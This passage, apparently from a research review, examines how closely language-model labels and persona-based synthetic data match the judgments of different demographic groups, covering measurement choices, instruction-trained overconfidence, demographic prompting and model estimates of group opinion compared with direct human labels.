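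Correlations make the same gap look much larger. On POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini's labels correlated at 0.67 with the average ratings of White labellers and at 0.42 with those of Black labellers. But an average over several people contains less noise than a single person's label, and White labellers are far more numerous. If *ρ* is the correlation between two members of a group who label the same texts, then a model's correlation with the average of *n* labels is

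$$r_n=r_\infty\sqrt{\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}}$$

where *r*<sub>∞</sub> is its correlation with the average of an unlimited number of group members. In the hate-speech data of Santy and colleagues, White volunteers gave about six labels per post and Black volunteers about one. Agreement among the White volunteers was 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, which can serve as a rough value for *ρ*. Suppose that GPT-4o mini tracked the views of both groups equally well. Its correlation of 0.66 with the White average would then drop to about 0.48 for an average that rests on one label. The observed figure for Black volunteers was 0.41, so noise could account for much of the gap but probably not all of it.

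The racial gaps of instruction-trained models also kept their direction when each group had only one label per text. When Occhipinti and colleagues scored only whether a model's top rating matched the group's most common rating, most of these gaps grew, while most of the differences between groups disappeared for base models. The larger gap of 0.089 is therefore not evidence that base models are more biased than instruction-trained ones.

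The choice of measure can change which group the models' labels appear to match better. In four of the five datasets that Alipour and colleagues used, the models' labels correlated slightly more with women's ratings than with men's. But in their regression on exact matches, the odds that a model's label agreed with a person's rating were 2 to 4% lower for women than for men.

### Difficult texts

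Differences in how many divisive texts each group labelled are a poor explanation for the racial gap. Brown and colleagues repeated their analysis without the term for disagreement among labellers, and the results for the groups hardly changed. Alipour and colleagues controlled for how difficult each text was, how harshly each person rated it compared with others, and how closely that person agreed with members of the same group. The share of variation that the regression explained (its pseudo-R²) rose from 0.015 to 0.213, but the coefficient for Black labellers moved further from zero, from −0.071 to −0.118.

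As with Brown's entropy term, the rise in explained variation is partly automatic, because the researchers calculated each text's difficulty from the same human labels they compared the model's labels with. Difficulty predicts well where a model will disagree with people, but in these data it does not explain why the model disagrees more with Black labellers.

### Habits in using the scale

A model that is generally too harsh or too lenient will match the group whose ratings are closest to its own, even if it has learned nothing about that group. On a politeness scale from 0 to 1, the models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested rated emails 0.38 on average, while people rated them 0.58. Of the three racial groups, Asian labellers gave the lowest ratings and Black labellers the highest. Half of the instruction-trained models were closest to Asian labellers on this task.

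The average ratings of White and Black labellers differed by 0.029. If a model rated every email as less polite than members of either group did, this difference alone would produce a gap of 0.029 in *s*. Some of the racial gap on politeness may therefore come from a general tendency to underrate emails, which a developer could correct without demographic data.

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) show how such a habit can look like a preference for one country's norms. They generated 626 pictures of food, fashion and architecture, half with American and half with mainland Chinese content, and wrote a question of taste or judgment for each. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in mainland China may see the stores as a reliable source of fresh meals. Five American and five Chinese labellers rated the pictures on a five-point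 scale. Labellers from the same country agreed well, but the two countries' average ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.12).

Ratings from six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, were closer overall to the Chinese labellers' ratings than to the American labellers'. The models' average error was 1.03 points against the Chinese ratings and 1.37 against the American ones. These figures combine neutral prompts with equal numbers of prompts that assigned an American or a Chinese persona. Nearly all of the difference came from the pictures with Chinese content, on which the average error was 0.94 against the Chinese ratings and 1.83 against the American ones. Models from American companies were also closer to the Chinese ratings on these pictures, by a slightly smaller margin.

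The main reason was that the models avoided low ratings. Only 6 to 16% of their ratings were a 1 or a 2. Even on the 213 pictures that the American labellers rated 2 or lower on average, no model gave a 1 or a 2 more than 24% of the time. The models therefore matched whichever country's labellers gave higher ratings, and these were usually the Chinese labellers on the pictures where the two countries disagreed most.

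Lee and colleagues do not attribute the whole tilt to the models' reluctance to give low ratings, since some of the tilt remained when they told the models to answer as Americans. But they had ten labellers, all familiar with both cultures, and chose many of the pictures because the two countries would disagree about them. With a different selection of pictures, the same reluctance could have made the models look American.

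### Labellers' countries

The labellers' country is another possible explanation, though not a strong one, for why results from POPQUORN, whose labellers are American, differ from those on the international volunteers. At least three quarters of the volunteers' hate-speech labels came from people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries.

Country did seem to matter in the other half of the project by Santy and colleagues, in which volunteers judged how acceptable various actions were. GPT-4's labels correlated at 0.74 with the judgments of people from English-speaking countries, but at 0.47 with those of each of two other groups, people from Latin America and people from African and Islamic countries. These two groups gave only about one label per action, so noise must have lowered their figures. Having few labels does not always produce a low correlation, though, since the figure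 for people from Confucian countries such as China was also 0.74 with fewer than two labels per action. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, report a more specific mismatch. They ran four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four datasets about hate speech, violence, offensiveness and unacceptable comments. They picked out "ghost predictions", labels that none of a text's human labellers had given. For each model, they summarised how unusual these predictions were relative to a calibration sample. They built a similar summary for each human labeller and ranked the labellers by similarity to the model. If a model matched all demographic groups equally well, about 25% of each group would be in the most similar quarter of labellers.

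With model summaries from three of the four datasets, men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa always had the lowest share, at 21 to 22%, and women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania always had the highest, at 28 to 29%. Lai and colleagues suggest that web text under-represents African views about what is offensive, and that all the models learned from similar text.

The evidence for this is weak. The human labellers in every comparison came from the fourth dataset, the only one with a balanced range of backgrounds, so most comparisons compared a model's behaviour on one collection of texts with people's behaviour on another. On the fourth dataset's texts, the share of young Sub-Saharan men in the most similar quarter was 13% for one Llama model and 27% for another. There were 169 of these men, and the standard error for a random group of that size is about 3 points, so 21 to 22% is only about one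 standard error below 25%. The shares also barely changed between models or between the three datasets. Lai and colleagues believe this reflects shared training text, but it could equally mean that the shares depend mostly on the labellers and the method.

### What a developer can assume

The difference in how closely models match White and Black labellers is the most reliable of these results. It appears with several measures and in several pools of labellers, and differences in text difficulty do not explain it. In studies that compare models with individual people, the gap is about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, or a few percentage points of agreement. The evidence comes from English-language, mostly American data.

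A developer cannot assume that a result for gender, age or education on one task will hold on another. A team that corrected its politeness labels for a lean towards college graduates would make its offensiveness labels worse by applying the same correction to them. The only safe approach is to collect some human labels for each task.

Preferences between answers may depend even more on the choice of model. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 models compared 50,013 pairs of answers, overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity, correctness and detail. On average, two models chose the same overall winner 74% of the time. After excluding two models that were too sensitive to the order of the answers, the researchers found that the remaining 19 agreed on 86% of the individual qualities even when they chose different winners.

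The models differed mainly in how much weight they gave each quality. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, while Gemma 4 31B gave following instructions more weight than correctness. The two models might therefore prefer different answers to the grieving woman, even though they would describe both answers in much the same way. Cao and colleagues did not collect demographic data, so their results can't show which groups share either model's weighting.

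### How instruction training removes disagreement

Even a model that favoured no group could misrepresent people by being too sure of one answer. Occhipinti and colleagues measured how widely models spread their probability over the *K* = 5 ratings with normalised entropy:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k$$

The entropy is 0 when one rating has all the probability and 1 when all five are equally likely. The average was 0.919 for base models and 0.274 for instruction-trained ones. A model that gave the five ratings probabilities of 37, 25, 19, 11 and 8% would have an entropy of about 0.92, and one that put 84% on a single rating and 16% on another would have an entropy of about 0.27.

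Lower entropy is appropriate for texts on which people agree, and the instruction-trained models matched people better overall, by 0.077 in *s*. Much of the base models' wide spread is close to a uniform guess, so it can't replace knowledge of how people disagree.

This becomes a problem on contested items. For the Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies, Llama 70B without a profile gave 52% probability to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 3. If a developer kept only the most probable label, the dataset would record a 4, which none of the eight human labellers gave.

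A 4 would be what Lai and colleagues call a ghost prediction. In their study, larger models were more confident in such predictions than smaller models were. The models tended to be less certain about texts that people disagreed on, but only weakly so in some datasets. Developers can therefore use low confidence to help find contested items, but they cannot assume that people agree whenever a model is confident.

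A label can also be exactly right on average and still erase the disagreement. For a whole dataset, the variance of the human labels *y* has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y)=\operatorname{Var}(\mu_i)+\operatorname{E}(\sigma_i^2)$$

Here *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the average human rating of text *i*, and *σ<sub>i</sub>*² is the variance among the people who rated it. A model that labelled every text with its human average would reproduce the differences between texts perfectly but none of the disagreement among raters of the same text, *σ<sub>i</sub>*².

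Asking the same model repeatedly does little to recover the minority view. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a secular reply to a grieving woman and 40% prefer a religious one, but a model chooses the secular reply with a probability of 95%. Ten labels drawn from the model would all favour the secular reply about 60% of the time, while ten randomly chosen people would all favour it less than 1% of the time. The developer would have ten labels, as in a careful human study, and would usually conclude that nobody wanted the religious reply.

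This overconfidence may also contribute to the gaps between groups. When a model gives one confident label per text, a group with more internal disagreement will look worse represented, even if the model gets the group's average right. For example, if everyone in one group rates a text 3 and another group splits evenly between 2 and 4, a label of 3 matches every rating in the first group but is one point off every rating in the second. Sun and colleagues found that average ratings from Black and Asian labellers varied more than those from White labellers, though this may be partly because each average came from fewer people.

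## Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Default labels match some groups better than others, so one remedy is to tell the model whose judgment to give. In demographic prompting, the developer adds a profile, such as "a Black woman" or "a man aged 60 to 69", and asks the model to judge or write as a member of that group. Developers also create thousands of these profiles, called personas, in proportions that match a census, and have a model produce prompts, answers or labels for each one. Profiles improve the labels in some tests, but instruction-trained models often exaggerate or invent differences between groups. Even when a set of personas matches a population's demographics exactly, the answers it produces may not match the population's answers.

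### How profiles change the labels

Occhipinti and colleagues gave their 23 models profiles with one or two attributes, chosen from gender, age, race and education. This produced about 268,000 pairs of a text and a profile for each model. For every pair, they checked whether the profile moved the model's ratings closer to those of the group it named.

Profiles improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-trained models, the kind a developer would normally use as a labeller, profiles improved the match for five, left it unchanged for two and worsened it for five. The average effect was close to zero.

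That average combines opposite effects on different groups. Profiles brought the instruction-trained models' ratings slightly closer to those of men, White people, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, but moved them away from those of women, Asian people, Black people and people with graduate degrees. The similarity score *s* fell most for ratings of offensiveness, by 0.035 for women and for Asian labellers, 0.074 for Black labellers and 0.087 for Black women. The last two drops are equivalent to moving about 30% and 35% of the probability one step in the wrong direction on a five-point scale. For intimacy, *s* fell reliably only for Black labellers (by 0.018), and for politeness it did not fall reliably for any minority group.

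Adding a Black profile to correct default offensiveness labels that fit Black labellers poorly would therefore usually have made the fit worse. Using a larger model would not have solved the problem. Larger instruction-trained models matched people better overall, but a model's size had almost no relation to how much a profile improved its match (a correlation of 0.016).

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared the answers of two open-weight chat models with more than 70,000 answers that Americans had given to the World Values Survey. Giving the models profiles with several attributes did not clearly improve the overall match and often made it worse. The match hardly changed on most questions, but errors were much larger on a few questions and for some under-represented groups.

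### Exaggerated and invented differences

An accurate profile would change a model's average rating by as much as the group's actual ratings differ from everyone else's. Occhipinti and colleagues compared the two amounts on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives some of their results for instruction-trained models.

| Task and group | Group's real difference from the average | Change caused by the profile |
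|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black labellers | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian labellers | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness, Black labellers | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Intimacy, Black labellers | +0.048 | +0.030 |

Black labellers found the comments more offensive than average, by about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale. The Black profile raised the models' ratings by about a third of a step, which exaggerates the difference by roughly 50%. The female profile also raised the models' offensiveness ratings, although women's ratings were almost the same as everyone's. On politeness, the Asian profile moved the models' ratings in the wrong direction. But the models understated how much Black labellers differed on politeness and intimacy.

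Exaggeration alone cannot explain why the match with Black labellers got worse. If a model's ratings started at the overall average, they would be 0.052 too low for Black labellers before the profile was added and 0.028 too high afterwards, which is an improvement. But if the model was already too harsh and started 0.05 above the overall average, its ratings would match Black labellers' average almost perfectly by coincidence, and adding the profile would leave them 0.078 too high. The observed loss of 0.074 suggests that many of the models were already too harsh in this way.

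The results across models support this explanation. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the worse the match became (correlation −0.93). On politeness, where the models rate emails too low, higher ratings improved the match (0.75), although only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed. A better score after adding a profile is therefore weak evidence that the model's ratings reflect anything specific to the group. Developers could first correct the model's general tendency to rate too high or too low, then measure what the profile adds.

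An earlier experiment, *Diverse, but Divisive* (Neumann, Lee and colleagues, 2024), also found that GPT-3.5 Turbo exaggerated real gender differences when told to answer as a man or as a woman. It compared the model's answers with those of American workers, who rated how likely 160 fact-checked claims were to harm some demographic groups more than others. The researchers expected men and women to disagree on some topics, such as abortion and immigration, but not on others, such as sport and the weather. The model exaggerated gender differences even on topics where people's answers differed little. But only 27 workers rated the claims, so the size of the real gender gap is uncertain, and the model is several generations old.

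### Where profiles have helped

Flawed ratings can still be useful if they fill gaps in human data. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) built a network that predicts how individual labellers will rate a text, and tested whether ratings from personas could improve its predictions.

They first compared the persona ratings with human ones. Llama 3.3 70B was the best of their four models overall. Its ratings were closer to people's than always guessing the dataset's average on offensiveness (an average error of 0.78 points, compared with 0.82 for the guess), chatbot safety (0.49 compared with 0.83) and toxicity (0.93 compared with 1.05). Guessing the average was better on politeness and on how well doctors communicated with patients.

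Xu and colleagues then added persona ratings to the human ratings that trained their network. This reduced the network's errors on offensiveness and safety, but had little effect on politeness and did not help with the doctor–patient conversations. The researchers suggest that judgments of a doctor's manner depend too much on personal experience of health care for persona ratings to help, and they advise against ever replacing the ratings of real, diverse people with synthetic ones on such tasks.

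The gains may not have come from representing more viewpoints. Randomly chosen personas helped more than personas selected to add contrasting views, so the extra ratings may just have given the network a steadier estimate of each text's rating. Adding the same number of default labels instead would test whether the personas mattered. The network also had plenty of human data, since at least 85% of the labellers in the offensiveness and safety tests had also supplied training ratings.

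Profiles had a different effect on image safety, where they slightly improved a model's agreement with people. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe the DIVE dataset, for which 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity rated the harmfulness of 1,000 images together with the prompts behind them. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters rated the same images. The researchers compared the ratings using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two raters order items, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The average correlation with people was 0.024 without a profile and 0.23 with one. Adding worked examples to the profile helped with some groups and hurt with others. Rastogi and colleagues call the improvement small and inconsistent, and consider the model's overall ability to simulate human ratings low.

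The improvement probably has little to do with differences between groups. It was about the same for every gender, age group and ethnicity, with final correlations of 0.21 to 0.25. People's ratings also differed only modestly by group. For example, a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Without a profile, the model's ratings barely correlated with anyone's, so adding one may have changed how the model handled the task overall. Researchers could test this by comparing each group's ratings with those of a model given another group's profile. If the correlation rose just as much, the group named in the profile would not explain the improvement.

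### Simulating people in 59 countries

Most of these tests used American labellers. Jian and colleagues tested profiles on a wider population, using 160 questions from the World Values Survey. They divided the respondents into 2,420 groups, each defined by a country and two other attributes, such as gender and age. They then asked nine open-weight models to answer as a member of each group ("You are a female. Your age falls into the 18-24 range...").

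The models simulated people in richer countries more accurately. Accuracy was highest for Australia, North America and Europe, and lower for several Middle Eastern countries, such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy rose with income per person, internet use and the quality of government. A second international survey showed the same main pattern. These correlations between countries don't establish the cause, but a shortage of online text from poorer countries is a plausible one.

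The errors can be large. Over 95% of Iraqis said they trusted their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B, the most accurate model on average, predicted about 40% for both countries. On more than half of the questions, its answers for Iraq were closer to real American answers than to real Iraqi ones. This does not necessarily mean that the model copied Americans, because a prediction that avoids extremes will be closer to the answers of any country where opinion is more divided than in Iraq.

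An example from Jordan is clearer evidence of a shift towards American views. When forced to choose, 90% of Jordanians put security before freedom, while 70% of Americans chose freedom. When Qwen2.5-72B answered as Jordanians in English, it gave freedom a probability of 100%. In Arabic, it gave security a probability of 79%.

Asking the models questions in Arabic, Chinese or Spanish usually improved accuracy for countries where those languages are spoken. But for four of the eight models tested, the gains were mainly for particular language groups, so the favoured countries changed but some were still favoured over others.

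The researchers got better results by searching the survey for three questions related to the one they were asking and telling the model how members of the group had answered them. This improved accuracy for nearly all the models and usually made it more even across countries. For GLM-4-9B, the coefficient of variation between countries fell from 0.049 to 0.026. The study also tried preference training, which did not help as consistently.

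The results also depended on how the researchers selected the related questions. A plain keyword search helped lower-income countries most clearly. When Qwen2.5-7B expanded the search terms, its accuracy became more closely tied to national income than before, possibly because its assumptions influenced which questions the search found.

The method requires that someone has already surveyed the group on related subjects. A developer could use it to extend human data to new questions, but would have no data to give the model for a group that no one has surveyed.

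### Matching the personas and matching their answers

Persona-based data generation uses many profiles at once. Getting their proportions right solves only one of two problems. Let *w_g* be group *g*'s share of the population and *p_g* the share of its members who would choose a certain answer, and let a hat mark the same quantities in the persona data. The error in the overall result is then

$$\sum_g \hat{w}_g\hat{p}_g-\sum_g w_g p_g=\sum_g(\hat{w}_g-w_g)\,\hat{p}_g+\sum_g w_g(\hat{p}_g-p_g)$$

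The first sum on the right comes from the wrong mix of personas, and it disappears when the mix matches the census. The second comes from wrong answers within groups, which adjusting the mix does not correct. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) makes the same point about synthetic survey respondents.

If 70% of younger people and 50% of older people prefer the secular answer to the grieving woman's question, and the two groups are equally large, overall support is 60%. A developer matches this age mix by creating equal numbers of young and old personas. If 95% of the young personas and 85% of the old ones choose the secular answer, the dataset shows 90% support. If the figures are 80% and 40%, the total is correct, but the gap between the age groups is 40 points instead of 20. A developer who checked only the age mix and the total would miss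 this exaggeration.

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), one of the first preference datasets built this way, has 1,586 personas. It takes their demographic attributes from individual records of the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and adds personality traits, values and habits. GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer to a question from PRISM and then rewrote it to suit the persona. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers in each of its 317,200 pairs. When GPT-4 played the personas and chose between the answers, it agreed with these labels 96% of the time.

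To compare GPT-4 with humans, 80 people imitated 20 of the personas, with four people per persona. Cohen's kappa between GPT-4's choices and theirs was mostly 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This shows that GPT-4 and people draw similar conclusions from a written description. However, they may share a stereotype, so a person who fits the description might choose differently.

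Persona sets have since become much larger. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's software for generating synthetic data, including Nemotron-Personas, a collection that covers regions with about 2.4 billion people. Nvidia has used the collection to train its Nemotron models, and other developers have adopted it for training, safety tests and evaluation. The software draws attributes from chosen statistical distributions before a model writes any text, so developers can compare the final mix with the intended one. This matters because quality filters may remove some kinds of record more often than others. The comparison tests the first sum in the formula, but testing the second requires answers from real people.

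Some studies have people check persona data but don't compare the data with the population it represents. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which generates preferences for training digital assistants, five raters judged whether 600 examples were plausible for the persona and the situation. A preference can be plausible even if few members of the group hold it. The paper leaves the realism of individual personas to later work.

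A stricter test compares each persona's answers with those of a real person. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) argues for using answers that the model has not seen, from the same people the personas represent. In three tasks, *MetaPersona* (2026) matches each synthetic persona to a survey respondent and scores it against that person's response.

Models have done poorly in the available results of such comparisons. *Synthia* (2025) selected personas whose demographics matched the respondents to two surveys. Across several ways of writing the personas, the earth mover's distance between their answers and the real ones was 0.34 to 0.49, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 for the paper's human baseline. The personas also answered related questions much less consistently than people did. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of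 1, was 0.17 to 0.41 for the personas and about 0.8 for people.

### Personas that vary too little

The largest of these comparisons is *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026). It built one persona for each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries, using the person's recorded attributes, including personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as these personas.

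The attributes predicted the models' answers far better than they predicted people's. With variance scaled so that the human answers have a total of 1, the variance that the attributes could predict was 0.19 for people, 0.62 for Gemini (3.2 times as much) and 0.47 for GPT-5-mini (2.4 times). The variance they could not predict was 0.81 for people, but only about 0.27 for Gemini and 0.17 for GPT-5-mini. The synthetic data therefore exaggerated differences between kinds of people and understated differences among similar people.

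Suchecki and Florès use the term "over-determination" for a model giving roughly the answer it associates with a profile, when real people with that profile give many different answers. The models' answers correlated more strongly with the estimated average for a profile (0.59 and 0.55) than a typical real person's answer did (0.44). But they correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the individuals they were supposed to represent.

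This explains how persona data can have reasonable averages and still misrepresent a group. Creating more personas with the same profile will not recover minority views. Repeating the question helps little, because repeated runs added only 12% as much variation as the attributes left unexplained among people.

### Giving the model more than a profile

Developers can replace the demographic profile with evidence of what particular people think. A labeller's past labels predict new ones better than demographics do. According to Occhipinti and colleagues, earlier research found that a labeller's stated values also predict labels better than demographics do.

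*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test for preference data. In the study, 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers, choosing one answer or "neutral", and later explained their choices while watching a replay of their work. A model then predicted each annotator's choices on new pairs after seeing up to eight of that person's earlier choices.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly predicted 58.1% of annotators' choices about harmlessness when given eight of each annotator's earlier choices and the reasons for them, up from 48.2% without any information about the annotator. For helpfulness, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 55.8%. The researchers recommended this set-up. Averaged over all models and kinds of information, the gains were only 2.8 percentage points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness. Records of where annotators clicked and how long they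 looked at each part of the screen often made predictions worse.

Some of the improvement came from information about the individual annotator. Predictions were 2.8 points better for harmlessness and 4.4 points better for helpfulness when the examples came from the annotator being predicted rather than from other annotators. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, the model predicted their exact choice about 36% of the time, whereas a majority label is always wrong in such cases.

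But the method was not reliably more accurate than always guessing the annotator's most frequent label. That guess would be useless as training data because it gives the same verdict on every pair, but the comparison shows that a few examples reveal little about a person. The study also had too few annotators to test whether the predictions represent demographic groups.

Models can also exaggerate the importance of a stated personal value, as they do with race or gender. In the study by Suchecki and Florès, personal values accounted for about a third of the predictable variation in people's answers, but for more than half in Gemini's and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's.

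Survey answers from many people seem more useful for representing a population. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) used 80% of each person's answers to write a description of that person, then tested how well a model predicted the remaining 20%. Across many people, the combined predictions were close to the real distribution of answers, partly because individual errors averaged out.

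In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned survey answers into preference data. They selected 100 people from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, matching each country on sex, age and education. For each person and each group of related questions, they gave a model the person's demographic profile and actual answers. The model wrote a realistic request for advice, one reply that fitted the person's answers and one that took an opposing view. The two replies differ in values by design, so the label marking the preferred reply can record a value the person holds.

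The conversion preserved much of the survey's information. A simple classifier correctly identified which of five countries a respondent came from for 89% of the original survey records and 78% of the generated ones, compared with 20% by chance. Differences between people from the same country also remained about as large.

Agarwal and colleagues then compared this approach with persona-based generation for India. They used the same procedure and number of examples, but one dataset started from survey answers and the other from varied personas. They trained a Llama model on each and compared its answers with India's scores in GLOBE, a study of cultural differences among middle managers. The survey-based data reduced the error by 18.1% and the persona-based data by 7.0%. Across five countries, naming the user's country in the prompt reduced the error by no more than 6.3%.

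Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model and chose the one more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained model's answer with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the Brazilian result could be due to chance. The evaluators were mostly young and male, and they saw the prompts on which the two models' scores differed most. They judged what was typical of their country, so they could have chosen a recognisable stereotype even where few of them would have wanted that answer themselves.

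## How many human labels a model's estimate is worth

Demographic prompting asks a model to answer as one member of a group. A developer can instead ask it to estimate how the whole group would judge an item, such as the percentage of women who would find a comment toxic. Researchers call this perspective-taking, and people can do it too. It provides the strongest argument for model labels, because most datasets have only a handful of labels per item, and so few people can easily differ from their group's average. A model's estimate may be closer to that average, even though it isn't anyone's actual opinion.

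### Perspective-taking as estimation

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, put this argument in statistical terms. The quantity to estimate is the average judgment of item *x* among all members of group *g*:

$$f^*(x,g)=\operatorname{E}_{h\sim g}[Y_h(x)]$$

Here *Y<sub>h</sub>*(*x*) is the judgment of a randomly chosen group member *h*. If the judgment is 1 for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic", *f*\* is the share of the group who find the comment toxic. For a choice between two candidate answers, *f*\* is the share who prefer the first, which fully determines the distribution of the group's choices. On a five-point scale, *f*\* is only the group's mean rating, which can hide disagreement.

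Nobody can observe the group's average judgment, *f*\*, without asking every member. Researchers can ask some members for their own judgments (direct labels), or ask a person or a model to estimate the average. They can compare these methods by mean squared error, the expected squared distance between an estimate and *f*\*.

Suppose that a researcher averages *k* estimates. Each one equals *f*\* plus a systematic error *μ*, the bias, plus a random error that averages zero and has variance *V*. The random errors of any two estimates have a correlation of *γ*. The expected squared error of the average is then *μ*² plus the variance of the averaged random errors. That variance is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*²:

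$$\frac{kV+k(k-1)\gamma V}{k^2}=\gamma V+\frac{1-\gamma}{k}V$$

The total error is therefore

$$\text{MSE}_k=\mu^2+\gamma V+\frac{1-\gamma}{k}V$$

Adding more estimates reduces only the last term. It doesn't change the squared bias or the floor *γV*, which comes from random errors that the estimates share.

Direct labels from randomly chosen members have no bias and no shared error. For a yes-or-no judgment, each label has a variance of *f*\*(1 − *f*\*), so the average of *k* direct labels has an expected squared error of *f*\*(1 − *f*\*)/*k*. If 30% of a group find a comment toxic, one direct label has an error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A model that always answers 50% has no variance and a bias of 0.2, so its squared error is 0.04. Five direct labels have about the same error as the model, at 0.042. Six have an error of 0.035, and 20 have an error of about 0.01.

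The model in this example uses no information about the comment or the group. It does well because one person's yes or no is a rough measure of a percentage. An answer of 50% is more accurate than three direct labels whenever the true share is between 25% and 75%, so being worth several human labels is a lower standard than it sounds.

### One estimate against several people

Amin and colleagues tested the argument on 120 online comments, balanced by how toxic they were and which group they targeted. American crowdworkers gave their own ratings of the comments, and the share of each group that chose "toxic" or "very toxic" served as that group's true value. Each comment had about 54 direct ratings from women, about 54 from men, and only about 15 from the 97 non-binary participants.

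Other participants estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic, choosing from bands such as 31–40%. Models from the GPT, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families received nearly the same instructions and gave a percentage. Neither the people nor the models saw the direct ratings.

For all three gender groups, one estimate from any of the three GPT models in the main comparison was closer than one person's estimate to the true share of the group who would find a comment toxic. People tended to underestimate this share, and their estimates varied widely. The models had less bias and far less variance. For women's judgments, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct labels from women.

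Five ratings per comment is a normal labelling budget. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) recommended that number as the best balance between cost and accuracy, though it warned that no combined label would suit every demographic group. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) analyses a dataset with about five ratings per comment, supplied by 17,280 Americans. The ratings come from the whole population, so a group that makes up a tenth of it contributes, on average, one rating for every two comments. If a model's estimate for that group were worth even three direct labels, it would be more informative about the group's view of a comment than the dataset is.

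The estimates would still be imprecise. If the true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, an estimate worth three to five direct labels would typically be off by 18 to 24 percentage points, and answering 50% every time would be worth two labels. The models did better than answering 50% every time, but a developer who can afford 20 or more labels from a group should not expect a model to match them.

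The advantage also depends on the model. Some models did worse than people at perspective-taking, and larger models were not always better. Adding definitions of toxicity to the prompt generally helped two of the three GPT models that the researchers examined most closely, but adding three worked examples made the third, GPT-5.1, less accurate.

### Why people misjudge other groups

Amin and colleagues divide the bias *μ* into two parts. The first is a distorted picture of who belongs to the group, and the second is the error made in turning that picture into a number. If the two parts are *a* and *b*, then

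$$\mu^2=(a+b)^2=a^2+b^2+2ab$$

Suppose a man estimates what share of women would find a remark harassing. He may think mainly of women who are unlikely to object, and may also apply his own higher threshold. If each error lowers his estimate by 10 percentage points, the squared error is 0.04, twice the 0.02 he would get by squaring the two errors separately and adding them. The researchers argue that a person's identity often pushes both errors in the same direction. A model's two errors may come from different stages of training, so they could be unrelated or even cancel out.

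People were indeed less accurate when estimating the other gender's judgments, while the model's accuracy varied less. But people's accuracy fell most when women estimated men's judgments, which is the opposite of the researchers' example. The experiment measured only the total error, so it cannot show that the two parts of that error reinforced each other.

A comparison of models before and after instruction training provides some indirect support. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this training raised the size of the average bias from 0.009 to 0.098 and reduced the variance from 0.033 to about 0.001. The instruction-trained models' single estimates were more accurate overall, but their remaining error is mostly bias, which averaging more answers does not remove.

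### Telling one group from another

When groups mostly agree, a model can estimate each group's average fairly well without capturing how they differ. Amin and colleagues therefore ran a second test. For each comment, they subtracted the model's estimate for one group from its estimate for another, then correlated these predicted differences with the real ones. A model that gave both groups the same estimate would always predict a difference of zero.

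On women and men, people estimating their own group's judgments reached a correlation of 0.27. The best model, GPT-5.1 with moderate reasoning, reached 0.34, but the improvement was not statistically reliable. On men and non-binary people, the human estimates reached 0.31, compared with 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 32B and 0.07 for Qwen3 32B with reasoning. GPT-5.1 came close to the human result with little or moderate reasoning, but fell to 0.08 at the highest reasoning setting.

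This is moderate evidence that people know more about what separates these two groups. The researchers compared 19 models, and the differences they highlight have p-values of 0.02 to 0.03, which would not be significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Nobody did well at predicting how women and non-binary people differed. Amin and colleagues conclude that these groups largely agreed, but 15 non-binary raters per comment are too few to reveal small differences.

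### Narrower and rarer groups

Models should do worse on groups that appear less often in their training data. Amin and colleagues tested this on the chatbot safety ratings in DICES. All 16 models became less accurate as the target group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for racial groups that make up a smaller share of the American population. For example, they were larger for Black people than for White people.

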